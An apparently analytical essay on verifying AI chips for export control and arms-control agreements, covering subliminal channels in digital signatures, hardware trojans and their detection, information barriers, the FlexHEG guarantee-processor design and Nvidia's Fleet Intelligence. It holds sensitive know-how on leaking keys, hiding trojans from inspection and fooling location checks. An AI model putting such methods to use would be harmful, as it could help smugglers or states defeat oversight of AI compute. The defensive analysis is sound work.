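For example, let *p* be 23, *ω* be 5 and *u* be 7, so that *k* is 17. The sensor wants to sign the reading 12 and hide the number 9. It computes *x* = 5⁹ = 11 (mod 23) and *y* = 5. The host sees the reading 12 with a valid signature, because 5¹² and 17¹¹ × 11⁵ both leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The accomplice computes 12 − 7 × 11 = −65, which is 1 (mod 22), and divides it by 5 (mod 22) to get the hidden number, 9, since 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22.

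If the sensor generates *u* after both sides have sealed it, and keeps *u* secret from everyone, the accomplice can't do this calculation. But Anderson describes a slower method that needs no shared key. The signer tries one random number after another until the signature contains the right bits at an agreed position. Hiding ten bits takes about 1,000 attempts, which a computer can make very quickly.

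According to Anderson, the Carter administration wanted to shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow one signed bit indicating whether the silo held a missile, so Moscow could count the missiles without learning where they were. But ten hidden bits can identify any one of 1,024 silos, so the sensors could have revealed which ones to hit and wrecked the plan. This history comes mainly from Simmons, and ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's doubts about whether he remembered the background correctly. The same article says the NSA thought hiding bits this way would be easy to prevent in practice, but neither objection affects the mathematics.

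A chip that signs replies to a foreign server could leak data in the same way. Many current signature schemes use a 256-bit random number, which is as long as a strong encryption key, so one reply could leak the key that protects a data centre's files. If 100,000 chips each signed one reply a day, they could leak about 3.2 megabytes daily. That is far too little to steal a large AI model, but plenty to record which chips are busy and when.

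### Checking the messages instead of the device

The host can close much of this channel without examining the chip. Anderson recommends a signature scheme that makes no random choices, such as a fully deterministic form of RSA, a widely used public-key system. Each message then has exactly one valid signature, so a host that verifies a signature knows the signer could not have hidden anything in it.

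Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a more active role for the host, whose equipment relays every message and mixes its own random numbers into the exchange. The inspector can still confirm who sent each message, but the mixing scrambles anything the sender tried to hide in it. Desmedt also noticed that the inspector's questions could carry hidden messages to the device, so the host's equipment scrambles those too.

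A location check begins when a server sends the chip a fresh random number, which could secretly be a command to shut down. The host could guard against this kind of kill switch by mixing its own random number into the server's before it reaches the chip. Nobody in the server's country could then choose what the chip received, and the server could still check the reply once the host told it which number it had added.

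Some leaks would remain. Desmedt says a sender can also hide information in small timing variations, which need separate countermeasures. A host could hold every reply until a fixed time had passed, but this would make a delay-based location check less accurate. A fixed wait of 5 milliseconds would add 750 kilometres to the outer bound unless the verifier trusted the host's equipment enough to subtract the wait.

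Controlling the messages also doesn't stop a chip from disabling itself on a certain date or after a certain number of calculations, because neither trigger needs a message. To rule that out, the host has to know what is in the chip.

### Information barriers

A disarmament treaty might require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A gamma-ray detector can detect weapons-grade plutonium inside, but its full readings would also reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier keeps those details secret. It is a closed box that contains the detector and a small computer. The computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, then lights a green or a red lamp without showing anyone the readings.

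An inspector who built the box could make it secretly store or transmit the readings, and a host who built it could add a hidden switch that turned the lamp green for an empty container. So whichever side builds the box, the other has to examine it. Britain and Norway avoided having a single builder by designing a barrier together, in a project that began in 2007.

The host also won't let the inspector take the box home once it has measured a real warhead, because its memory may contain secrets. The inspector has to examine it beforehand, or choose at random between identical boxes and take away one that hasn't been near a warhead.

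Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, argues that deeper cuts in nuclear arsenals will depend on robust verification. He has worked on "vintage verification", which uses processors from the 1970s because their makers could hardly have planned to deceive a warhead inspector decades later. An AI chip can't be that old, but a simple part that only checks signatures might be.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists newer work on differential fuzz testing, including a January 2026 paper on gamma-ray detectors. Differential fuzz testing feeds large numbers of odd inputs to supposedly identical devices and compares their responses. It could expose a detector that behaves differently from the others, but it would probably miss a function triggered only by one secret number.

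Information barriers suggest that a verification device can protect secrets without a secret design. Both states may know how the device works, and only its measurement stays hidden. A chip mechanism could likewise report that a data centre had stayed under an agreed limit, without revealing what the centre had computed.

### What states accept without inspection

States regularly buy chips they can't inspect. Nvidia doesn't publish the full logic or the layout of its AI chips, yet Chinese buyers have paid smugglers a large premium for them. Reuters reported in January 2024, based on public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had also bought small numbers of Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale to China.

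These purchases disprove the second premise if one reads "only" literally. But buyers have some reason to trust an ordinary chip, because its maker would lose customers everywhere if anyone found a backdoor. A cautious buyer can also keep the chip off the internet. A security mechanism, by contrast, openly serves a foreign government and must communicate with it to be useful. A state may therefore reasonably demand more evidence about the mechanism than about the chip itself.

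After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered offering Pakistan the technology for permissive action links, which are code locks on nuclear weapons. The United States first wanted such locks to keep its own allies from using American weapons, according to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004). The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Pakistanis suspected American parts in their warheads could include a secret kill switch. Some American officials opposed sharing the locks because they thought it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons.

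Pakistan nevertheless accepted almost $100 million of other American help with nuclear security, including helicopters and detection equipment. A hidden function in a radiation detector couldn't have disarmed the country. Pakistan also didn't object to code locks as such, and its officials have said that it developed its own.

Inspection might have reduced Pakistan's suspicion, and in theory the United States could have allowed it safely. Anderson quotes the design goal for the American locks, which was that someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code. If the locks met that goal, showing Pakistan the drawings wouldn't have weakened them. But the drawings might still have revealed other things about the warhead, and Pakistan would have had to trust that the locks it received matched the drawings.

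Public documentation was not enough to earn China's trust in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and attests to the software a computer has started. An industry consortium led by American companies published the TPM's specification, but China restricted foreign encryption products and developed an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module, with Chinese ciphers.

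The specification described the chip's interface more than its design, so reading it couldn't rule out hidden functions in a foreign chip. China also wanted a domestic industry, and its officials might have rejected even a fully published foreign design. The next major version, TPM 2.0, supported Chinese ciphers, and Chinese companies now make chips that follow it. They could adopt the common specification once it allowed their own ciphers and they could build the chips themselves.

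Inspection does not guarantee that a rival state will accept a device. The state may still refuse it to help its own industry, to gain a concession, or because it doubts that the delivered chips match the design. Inspection is not always necessary either. A rival might accept a closed device that only reports, provided the rival controlled every message in and out and could keep its most important chips out of the scheme.

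That narrow exception doesn't cover a guarantee processor that can stop an AI chip from working, since a hidden date or counter could stop the chip without any message. It also doesn't cover the rival's role as inspector, when the device is in someone else's building and a false report could look exactly like a true one. For those uses the second premise is close to correct, and a rival would be unwise to accept a mechanism that its engineers could not examine or had not helped to build.

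## Why a published design does not prove what is in the chip

Suppose an American chipmaker published the complete design of a security mechanism, and Chinese engineers read all of it and found no hidden function. They would know what the factory was supposed to build, but the chips they received could still contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a circuit during design or manufacture.

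### Where a trojan can enter

Software turns a chip's code into a layout of standard cells, ready-made blocks from a library for the factory's process. Each cell contains a few transistors and performs one small operation, such as flipping a bit. The designer sends the finished layout to the factory as a file, and the factory uses it to make masks, the stencils through which it prints the chip layer by layer. The factory also adds traces of other elements, called dopants, which determine how each transistor conducts. Packagers, couriers, customs officials and warehouse staff then handle the chip before it reaches its owner.

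Someone could add a trojan at almost any of these steps. An employee or a supplier could put it in the code, and a corrupted design program could insert it during translation. A factory worker could replace one cell with another in the layout file. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), this takes only one person with access to the files, because normal production then carries the change through. After manufacture, a courier could swap the whole chip. Reading the published code could reveal only a trojan that is in the code.

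Dorschel and colleagues assume that the designer is honest and that someone tampers with the design afterwards. A rival state would suspect the designer too. Comparing chips with the designer's layout file wouldn't be enough, because the file might already include a trojan. The state's engineers would first have to confirm that the layout matched the published code. Chip companies routinely make this check on their own designs, but it requires details of the cell library that factories normally keep confidential.

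### Huang's case against trusting open hardware

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, built an open-source laptop with his colleague Sean Cross and was surprised that the press presented it as a computer people could trust. In *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem* (bunnie studios), he concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", because he has no inherent reason to trust either. Huang had edited chip masks, so he knew how much could change after the designers had finished.

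Software users can get around this problem with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of symbols. Changing a single bit produces a completely different string. If experts review a program and publish its hash, a user can compute the hash of his own copy and confirm that it is the program they reviewed. He doesn't have to read the code himself, which for the Linux kernel would mean reading 25 million lines.

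To compare a modern chip with its masks in full detail, an inspector usually has to strip it layer by layer and image each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. The inspector then has to assume that the other chips match the one destroyed. Huang, Cross and Marble's *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* describes this as a gap between the place of check and the place of use.

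A published design still helps a rival state check a chip for trojans. If inspectors can examine the design, a cheater has to hide the trojan somewhere else, usually as a physical difference between the chip and its design. Inspectors can look for that difference only if they know what the chip should contain.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Huang has also developed a partial remedy that leaves the chip working. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can detect some of this light with its infrared filter removed. Many chips sit face down on the circuit board with bare silicon on top. Huang (2023) explains in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that light shone through the back reflects off the lowest metal wires and reveals the layout, even when the chip is already in a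 finished product.

The wavelength limits the detail to about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). A typical logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 microns tall, so the picture shows memory blocks and the general texture of the logic, but not individual gates.

Huang would therefore combine the picture with a self-test whose result depends on the state of the chip's circuits. A trojan that disturbed the result would need extra circuitry to fake the right answer, and infrared inspection could detect that circuitry if it were large enough. By his rough calculation, a test at 28 nanometres would have to include only a few bits of state to make the trojan large enough to detect, though smaller processes would need more bits.

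The Baochip-1x, a security chip that Huang helped design, has a package that leaves its silicon open to infrared inspection. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip in a 22-nanometre process. In bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang considers an attacker who hides a few kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of words. The extra memory would not change the chip's size, and its effect on power consumption would be too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing differences.

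An infrared picture would expose an extra memory block, because even the smallest block is enormous at this scale. The number of blocks in the Baochip matches the published code. The picture also shows how many columns each block has, but not individual rows. Huang thinks an extra row would probably be detectable at 22 nanometres, though he can't rule out that a clever attacker with special access to the factory could fit one in. That would leave room for at most a few dozen hidden bytes. A 256-bit key needs only 32 bytes, although a trojan would also need circuitry to use it.

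Parts of the Baochip's design are closed, including the internal bus framework, the USB connection circuit and the analogue components, according to bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*. Huang compares these parts to wires, since data should pass through them unchanged, but he admits he can't rule out backdoors in them. The silicon also contains a proprietary ARM processor, because Huang added his own processors to unused space on another company's chip. The ARM processor is switched off in the Baochip version, but a rival state would want evidence that it stayed off.

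AI processors also sit face down, but an inspector would have to remove the cooling equipment to see the silicon. How clear the view is depends on the factory that made the chip. In 2024 bunnie studios reported that TSMC's wafers were fairly clear, while Intel's contained so much dopant that the view under ordinary infrared lamps was hazy. Some of the newest processes run power wires across the back of the chip, which would block much of the view.

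### Comparing chips with their design files

An electron microscope can show the individual cells that infrared light can't. Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested how well inspectors could use one to find trojans (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). They had chips from four manufacturing generations and the original design files because their colleague Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research.

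The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one of them, Moos, made 40 small changes to the design files instead. The others then searched for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing what the changes were or where he had made them. They exposed the lowest layers of each chip with chemical and mechanical treatment and took several thousand pictures. Software aligned the pictures with the design files and compared more than 1.5 million cells one by one.

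The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three that it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues give separate figures for the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another:

| Process | Swapped cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 |

The 496 false alarms are about one in every 3,000 cells, few enough for people to check by eye. But a method that finds only half of the swaps on the smallest chip isn't reliable enough for a treaty. The researchers hoped that a cleaner room and a better microscope would help, since one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres.

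### Changes that look like the original

Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to test whether better images would be enough. For each type of cell, they combined images of up to 50 examples to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Then they compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions.

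Five pairs of cells at 28 nanometres had identical via patterns, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. The closest pair at 65 nanometres was almost identical. Many of these pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a bit on unchanged and one that reverses it. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in an identical pair, because their vias are the same.

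To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. One of Ibex's circuits checks whether a program has permission to use protected functions. Swapping just two cells in a 28-nanometre layout made the circuit always grant permission, without moving any wires. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered chip, and the backdoor was crude, since anyone who ran a forbidden operation would notice that the operation succeeded. A backdoor that activated only on a secret signal would need many more swaps.

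In the same work, an improved detection method found all 24 of the original swaps, although it raised more than 5,000 false alarms at 65 nanometres. Designers can also avoid the look-alike cells. When the researchers barred nine cell types from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013 percent and its power consumption by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A government that wanted a rival to be able to inspect its chips one day would have to impose this restriction before the chips were made.

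In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues proposed an even subtler kind of trojan, which changes only the dopants in a few transistors and leaves every wire and via in place. Their example weakened a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's processors. The generator still passed its self-test and its 128-bit outputs looked random, but they could depend on as few as 32 unpredictable bits. If a chip used this generator to make its identity key, there would be only about 4.3 billion possible keys. Whoever planted the trojan could try them all and then forge the chip's attestations.

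Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that a suitable electron-microscope technique could make differences in doping visible. Huang wrote in 2023 that changes to dopants would escape infrared, X-ray and electron-microscope inspection, which was too pessimistic about electron microscopes. Dorschel and colleagues expect that applying the technique evenly across an entire chip would be difficult and expensive. Inspecting one small security processor this way might be affordable.

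### From 28 nanometres to current AI chips

Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations after the 28-nanometre chips that factories were already selling in 2011. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink, because tighter packing leads to more regular patterns. They found that cells were about equally similar on average at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, and clearly more similar at 28. But they had only one 28-nanometre library, so the prediction depends heavily on a single case.

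The number of cells is also a problem. A B200 has 208 billion transistors. If it had a billion logic cells (a hypothetical round number), one false alarm per 3,000 cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms. Checking each for a minute would take one person nearly three working years per chip. Better software might remove most of the false alarms, but the results at 28 nanometres are not evidence that anyone could inspect a whole AI chip today.

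Inspectors could concentrate on the security processor. With half a million cells, it would produce fewer than 200 false alarms at the same rate. But a trojan elsewhere on the chip might bypass the security processor or read its keys. The guarantee processor would be much easier to inspect on a separate chip made in an older process, though the AI chip could still contain a hidden way around it.

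### How many chips to destroy

Since inspection under an electron microscope destroys the chip, a state can examine only a sample. A random sample of 300 would very probably expose a supplier who had altered 1 percent of a large fleet, but only if inspectors recognised every alteration. If they recognise an altered chip only with probability *q*, and a share *f* of the fleet is altered, the chance of finding at least one among *n* chips is

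1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 1 percent, imperfect recognition quickly makes sampling more expensive:

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of success with 300 chips | Chips needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

At roughly $40,000 each, 300 B200s would cost $12 million and 3,000 would cost $120 million, before anyone paid for the laboratory work.

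The formula also assumes that each miss happens by chance, as when dust covers the altered cell, so inspectors get another chance with the next altered chip. If the alteration is a look-alike swap that their microscope can't reveal, they will miss it on every chip. Suppose there is an even chance that the trojan is of this kind, and that inspectors would certainly recognise any other kind. Destroying 300 chips then finds it with a probability of about 48 percent, and destroying a million would not raise that above 50 percent. Money for a larger sample would be better spent on a second method of inspection.

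How many chips a cheat needs to alter depends on the purpose. Shutting down a rival's computing would require altering a large share of its chips, which sampling is good at detecting. But one altered chip in the right data centre might be enough to leak a valuable key. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, a sample of 300 would include one about 3 percent of the time. An altered mask puts the same trojan in every chip printed from it, so inspectors need to sample only one, but they still have to recognise the change.

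The state also has to choose the chips itself, after delivery, or the supplier could send it clean ones to inspect.

### Proofs, builds, programmable chips and voting

Engineers can get further evidence without destroying anything. A formal proof shows that a circuit's logic follows a stated rule for every possible input, including those that testers would never have time to try. Such proofs are feasible for an open core as small as Ibex, whose developers publish formal checks of it against a precise description of its instruction set.

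A proof might show that no ordinary program can reach protected memory, but it covers only the rules that someone thought to state. A proof that every instruction gives the right result, for example, may not rule out a circuit that leaks a key through its power consumption. A proof also applies to the code, not the silicon. A proof about Ibex's permission circuit would remain valid even if the chip contained Dorschel and colleagues' two swapped cells, which let every program through.

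Reproducible builds do a similar job for firmware. The maker publishes the source code and the exact tools for compiling it, so anyone can produce an identical file with the same hash. A rival state's engineers can then confirm that the maker distributes the firmware they reviewed, but they still need to know that the chip runs it. As bunnie studios points out, malicious hardware could forge the hash. A chip could likewise attest to the approved firmware while running something else.

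For an earlier device, Huang chose a programmable chip, whose logic cells have no fixed purpose until the owner loads a design. A factory that wants to sabotage the logic that checks signatures doesn't know where it will be. The owner can make sabotage harder still by placing the logic at random each time. A trojan that worked wherever the logic ended up would have to alter so much of the chip that an ordinary X-ray could show the change in size.

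However, the chip Huang chose was a closed design, and at the time it relied on the manufacturer's proprietary software to turn code into a loadable design. Randomly placing the logic doesn't protect the fixed circuits that load the design and store its keys. Smugglers might also find the chip easier to defeat, because the best attack Huang knew of extracted the key that protects the loaded design after about 24 hours of measurements. Programmable chips are slower and use more power than fixed ones, so they could plausibly replace a small security processor but not the AI chip.

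Voting avoids relying on any single maker. Three processors from different companies, ideally in different countries, receive the same input, and a simple circuit accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of containing a trojan, the chance that two or more did would be 2.8 percent. A state could instead require all three to agree before accepting a report. One working processor without a trojan could then block a false report, but one processor with a fault or a trojan could block every report.

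The circuit that counts the votes also needs inspection, though it could be simple enough to build from large, old components. Voting doesn't stop a compromised processor from leaking data it has access to, or protect against a bug in software that all three run. Using different brands doesn't guarantee independence either, because TSMC makes the leading AI chips for both Nvidia and AMD, and one group inside a single factory might be able to alter both.

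## Arrangements between full secrecy and full publication

A maker can show a design to some people and hide it from others, or publish one part and keep the rest secret. Inspectors can also check what enters and leaves the building that houses the chip, without examining the chip itself. These options challenge the third premise, that one design cannot both stop smugglers and satisfy a rival state, because it assumes that whatever the rival learns will help the smugglers. The five arrangements below differ in what a smuggler learns, what a rival can check, and what the rival must take on trust.

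### Confidential inspection

Britain's inspection of products from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is the best-documented case of a country inspecting technology from a state it distrusted. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where engineers examined the source code of products it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre and employed the engineers, but they held British security clearances. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior British security official reported on the centre every year.

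The engineers found many flaws. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, plus 304 partial copies. Anyone who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss it in the others. British officials blamed such defects on bad engineering rather than on the Chinese state.

More basically, nobody could show that the equipment ran the code the engineers had read. Reproducible builds would have let them check, but Huawei controlled its build process poorly, and some of its tools produced different files from the same source. In 2019, nine years after the centre opened, the board still had no confidence that the code examined in Banbury was exactly the code running in British networks. Its next report described progress on some products.

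In May 2020 new American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could not vouch for equipment built with substitutes. In July the government, also under heavy American pressure, told phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The decision was not a response to the centre finding a backdoor. Ten years of inspection had taught the centre about particular products, and much of that knowledge lost its value once the parts changed.

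Microsoft has offered governments a lighter version since January 2003, letting them read the source code of Windows under confidentiality agreements. Russia and China joined within weeks. Access did not settle China's doubts, and in 2014 its central procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from government purchases. In 2016 Microsoft opened a "transparency centre" in Beijing, one of several where officials can study the code on Microsoft's premises. In 2017 it announced a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, developed with a state-owned company, which let the government use its own encryption. As with the Trusted Platform Module, China wanted control over the cryptography as well as access to the design.

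Confidential inspection would let a rival's engineers search a chip mechanism's logic for hidden functions. They could perhaps search the layout too, which factories won't let anyone publish. Smugglers would learn nothing unless someone leaked the design. The rival would still have to trust that the chips matched the design it inspected, and other countries would have to trust the rival's account of what it found.

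However, the rival state may itself tell the smugglers. Chinese officials who want their country to have the best AI chips have a reason to pass on anything that helps smuggled ones work. A 2009 American diplomatic cable, later published by WikiLeaks, raised a similar suspicion about Windows. It noted links between the Chinese body that had access to Microsoft's code and a security company that had employed a well-known hacker, but it did not trace any attack to the code. There is firmer evidence of a leak from another Microsoft programme, which warns security companies about flaws before Microsoft publishes repairs. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

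Anderson's model, as adapted earlier for flaws that stay in the chip, suggests that a leak of this kind would be worse than publication. A smuggler's success rate is *K* / (*λt*₀) for a secret design and *K* / (*t*₀ + *t*₁) for one published before manufacture. If the maker shows the design only to a state that passes it on and reports no flaws, the rate is *K* / *t*₀, because smugglers get the drawings but the outsiders who might have reported flaws do not. If secrecy makes flaws ten times harder to find and outsiders would test as much as the maker does, a leaked private inspection gives smugglers twice the success rate of publication and ten times that of a kept secret. A government that expects the rival to share what it sees should therefore publish anything it plans to show, early enough to repair the chip.

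China does have one reason to report flaws. Under mutual verification, it also relies on the mechanism in American chips, and any flaw that would let China cheat might let the United States cheat too. That reason disappears if a flaw works only in chips that China holds, or if China cares more about cheating than about catching the United States cheating.

How much a leak would matter depends on the mechanism. In the earlier example, secrecy added only $1,000 per chip for a smuggler with 20,000 chips. A leak from a private inspection would save him that amount, but not the cost of opening each enclosure. A state that wanted the design badly enough could reconstruct it from a chip without a leak. The objection is therefore decisive against a mechanism that depends mainly on nobody understanding it, but much weaker against one that takes fresh work to defeat on each device.

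### A published processor guarding a closed accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would publish the design of only the part of the hardware that checks the rules. This part, the guarantee processor, sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with an ordinary AI accelerator and its memory. The accelerator's own design can stay secret. The states concerned would also monitor how factories make the processors and enclosures.

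In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. A job that uses many accelerators would run roughly like this:

1. The operator declares which devices will take part and which of them may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it may send to. It can use a local table, or ask an outside authority that approves or records the request.
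3. It creates a random key for the job, encrypts that key so that only the approved devices can read it, and sends it to them.
4. The interlock encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure and decrypts what arrives, while the guarantee processor reads the traffic.
5. The guarantee processor signs a short statement, for example that the training run stayed under an agreed number of calculations, without revealing the model or the data.

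The encryption is there because a single chip reveals little about the job it belongs to. Each chip multiplies matrices, whether in a huge training run or a small permitted one. The flow of data between chips shows how large the job is. An operator who declared 1,000 chips could not secretly add 10,000 more, because the extra ones would lack the key.

Petrie and Aarne describe the accelerator as a black box. The guarantee processor needs little information about how the accelerator works, because the accelerator can receive instructions and deliver results only through that processor. This lets the chipmaker keep its trade secrets and makes it easier for engineers to fit the same interlock to different accelerators.

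How much the interlock sees depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of the computing power of an Nvidia H100 it would take to encrypt the traffic at three places, at about 75 operations per byte:

| Place on the data path | Traffic per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| Between neighbouring GPUs | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
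| On the way to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work instead of the accelerator. An interlock is easiest to add later at the network position, because the network card is a replaceable part. Amazon already puts its own cards into Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. But data that neighbouring GPUs send one another directly bypasses an interlock there. Engineers could seal all the neighbouring GPUs into one enclosure with the interlock at its edge, but the interlock could then verify only what the group as a whole took in and sent out.

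A smuggler who reads the published design learns how the guarantee processor decides whether to allow a job. If the design has a flaw, he may find a class break, an attack that works on every device of the same type. But the processor is small and simple enough for outsiders to test thoroughly, and most of the accelerator's complexity lies outside it. He could also open the enclosure and connect the accelerator directly, bypassing the processor, so the enclosure has to work even against someone who has the drawings.

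The rival's engineers can read the rules, test them, and confirm that the signed statements contain only what the agreement allows. They could learn more by destroying and examining a sample of chips, though silicon inspection has limits. They would still have to trust the accelerator itself in one important respect, because an interlock that controls its messages can't rule out a hidden timer that shuts it down.

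Updates raise a similar fear. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require new firmware at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the accelerator until the firmware arrives. If the United States and China must both approve each update, either can shut down every chip in both countries by refusing, which amounts to a kill switch that both sides know about. If approval from any two of three states is enough, no single state can block an update, but two of them could impose rules on the third. The states could instead let chips keep running under the old rules when an update fails to arrive, but some chips would then run with known flaws.

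The design is also far from being a product. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside. This gives useful evidence about the job the accelerator is running, but the prototype is much easier to build than an interlock that operates at 900 gigabytes per second.

### Published logic with a secret in each device

The guarantee processor signs its statements with a key, and a published design is safe only if learning one device's key doesn't help an attacker find another's. The conductive mesh described earlier can meet this condition because each chip derives its own key from measurements of its mesh. A smuggler who reads the published circuits, firmware and mesh drawings still doesn't learn any unit's measurements.

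The key's strength depends on how unpredictable the mesh is. Suppose a chip takes 100 measurements and can reliably distinguish eight levels in each, which gives three bits per measurement, or 300 bits in total. If neighbouring measurements tend to be alike, the real uncertainty may be only 150 bits. Measurements also drift with temperature, so the device has to store some correction data in the open, which might reveal another 50 bits. The remaining 100 bits are far too many to guess. With only 30 measurements, the same design would leave 30 bits, or about a billion possible keys, and a computer could try them all. These numbers are made up, but publication lets outsiders do the calculation with the real ones, whereas a secret design could have a 30-bit key without any customer knowing.

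Someone also has to record which key belongs to which device. As with the test-ban sensors, it is safest for the device to generate its keys after both states have watched its makers seal it, and to release only the public key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production could publish its own table of public keys, so that anyone can compare the tables and spot a false entry.

Opening each enclosure has to cost more than a smuggler would earn from the chip, and the need for cooling makes this harder to achieve. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall, and a published drawing shows where the openings are. Petrie and Aarne propose putting metal foam in the openings so that no straight path leads inside, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall. They also recommend placing the signal wires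 where a probe can reach them only after the mesh is destroyed.

The number of chips in each enclosure matters as much as the strength of the wall. At the earlier premium of $20,000 per chip, a smuggler would pay up to $20,000 to open an enclosure holding one GPU, but up to $1.44 million to open one holding a rack of 72. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they can follow standard rack sizes, but they give smugglers a larger reward for each break. Operators would also have to leave failed chips in place, because nobody would be allowed to open the rack.

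A rival state may object more to how the chip responds to tampering than to the key it holds. If the enclosure erases the key, nobody can trust the chip's statements any longer, but a determined smuggler may care only about the computing power. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider ways to destroy the chip: a capacitor that sends a surge through it, thousands of microscopic switches that close permanently, or a thin layer of material that burns very hot. Each of these looks like a kill switch to the chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message could trigger it. If the design is published, the rival can check that it includes no such connection. An agreement that requires only verification doesn't need chips to be destroyed, because an enclosure that shows traces of tampering is enough when inspectors will visit.

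### An open client with closed firmware and a closed server

Fleet Intelligence is the only one of the five arrangements already running on a large number of AI chips. Nvidia now requires specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Nvidia describes it as open source, but only part of it is.

The published part is the agent that customers install. Its source code is in NVIDIA's repository (NVIDIA, 2026) under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. NVIDIA's guide for programmers, *Development*, explains how to compile it. NVIDIA has also published a command-line client for the service, with a specification of its interface.

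The agent can report only the information it receives from other software. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, this information passes from the GPU to the driver, then through a management library called NVML to a program called Data Center GPU Manager, and then to the agent. NVIDIA presents this manager as open source too, but its *RPM Installation* instructions require a package called "datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary".

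| Component | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|
| Agent on the customer's computer | Yes, and they can build it themselves |
| Command-line client | Yes |
| Tool that collects the GPU's signed measurements | Nvidia describes it as open source |
| Data Center GPU Manager | Partly; the required package is labelled proprietary |
| Driver | Partly; Nvidia publishes one layer, but not the NVML library |
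| Firmware in the GPU | No |
| Correct values for the measurements | Nvidia sets them when it builds the firmware, which outsiders can't rebuild |
| Server that judges the measurements, and the dashboard | No, Nvidia runs them |

The documentation is least informative about location, which matters most for smuggling. None of the agent's published packages mentions location in its name or description. NVIDIA's *Usage* shows that the operator can type in a "compute zone" when enrolling a machine, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that a zone might be a data centre, a state or a country. The customer chooses this label, so a machine in Shanghai could be labelled "Malaysia".

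Nvidia may have a better check on its server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company had developed software that estimates a GPU's position from its telemetry and from network delays. The agent also stores an address for fetching a nonce, a fresh random number that stops anyone from replaying an old signed answer. A timed location check uses a nonce and a signature, but it also needs a clock, which the documentation doesn't mention. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said how it will verify location during audits.

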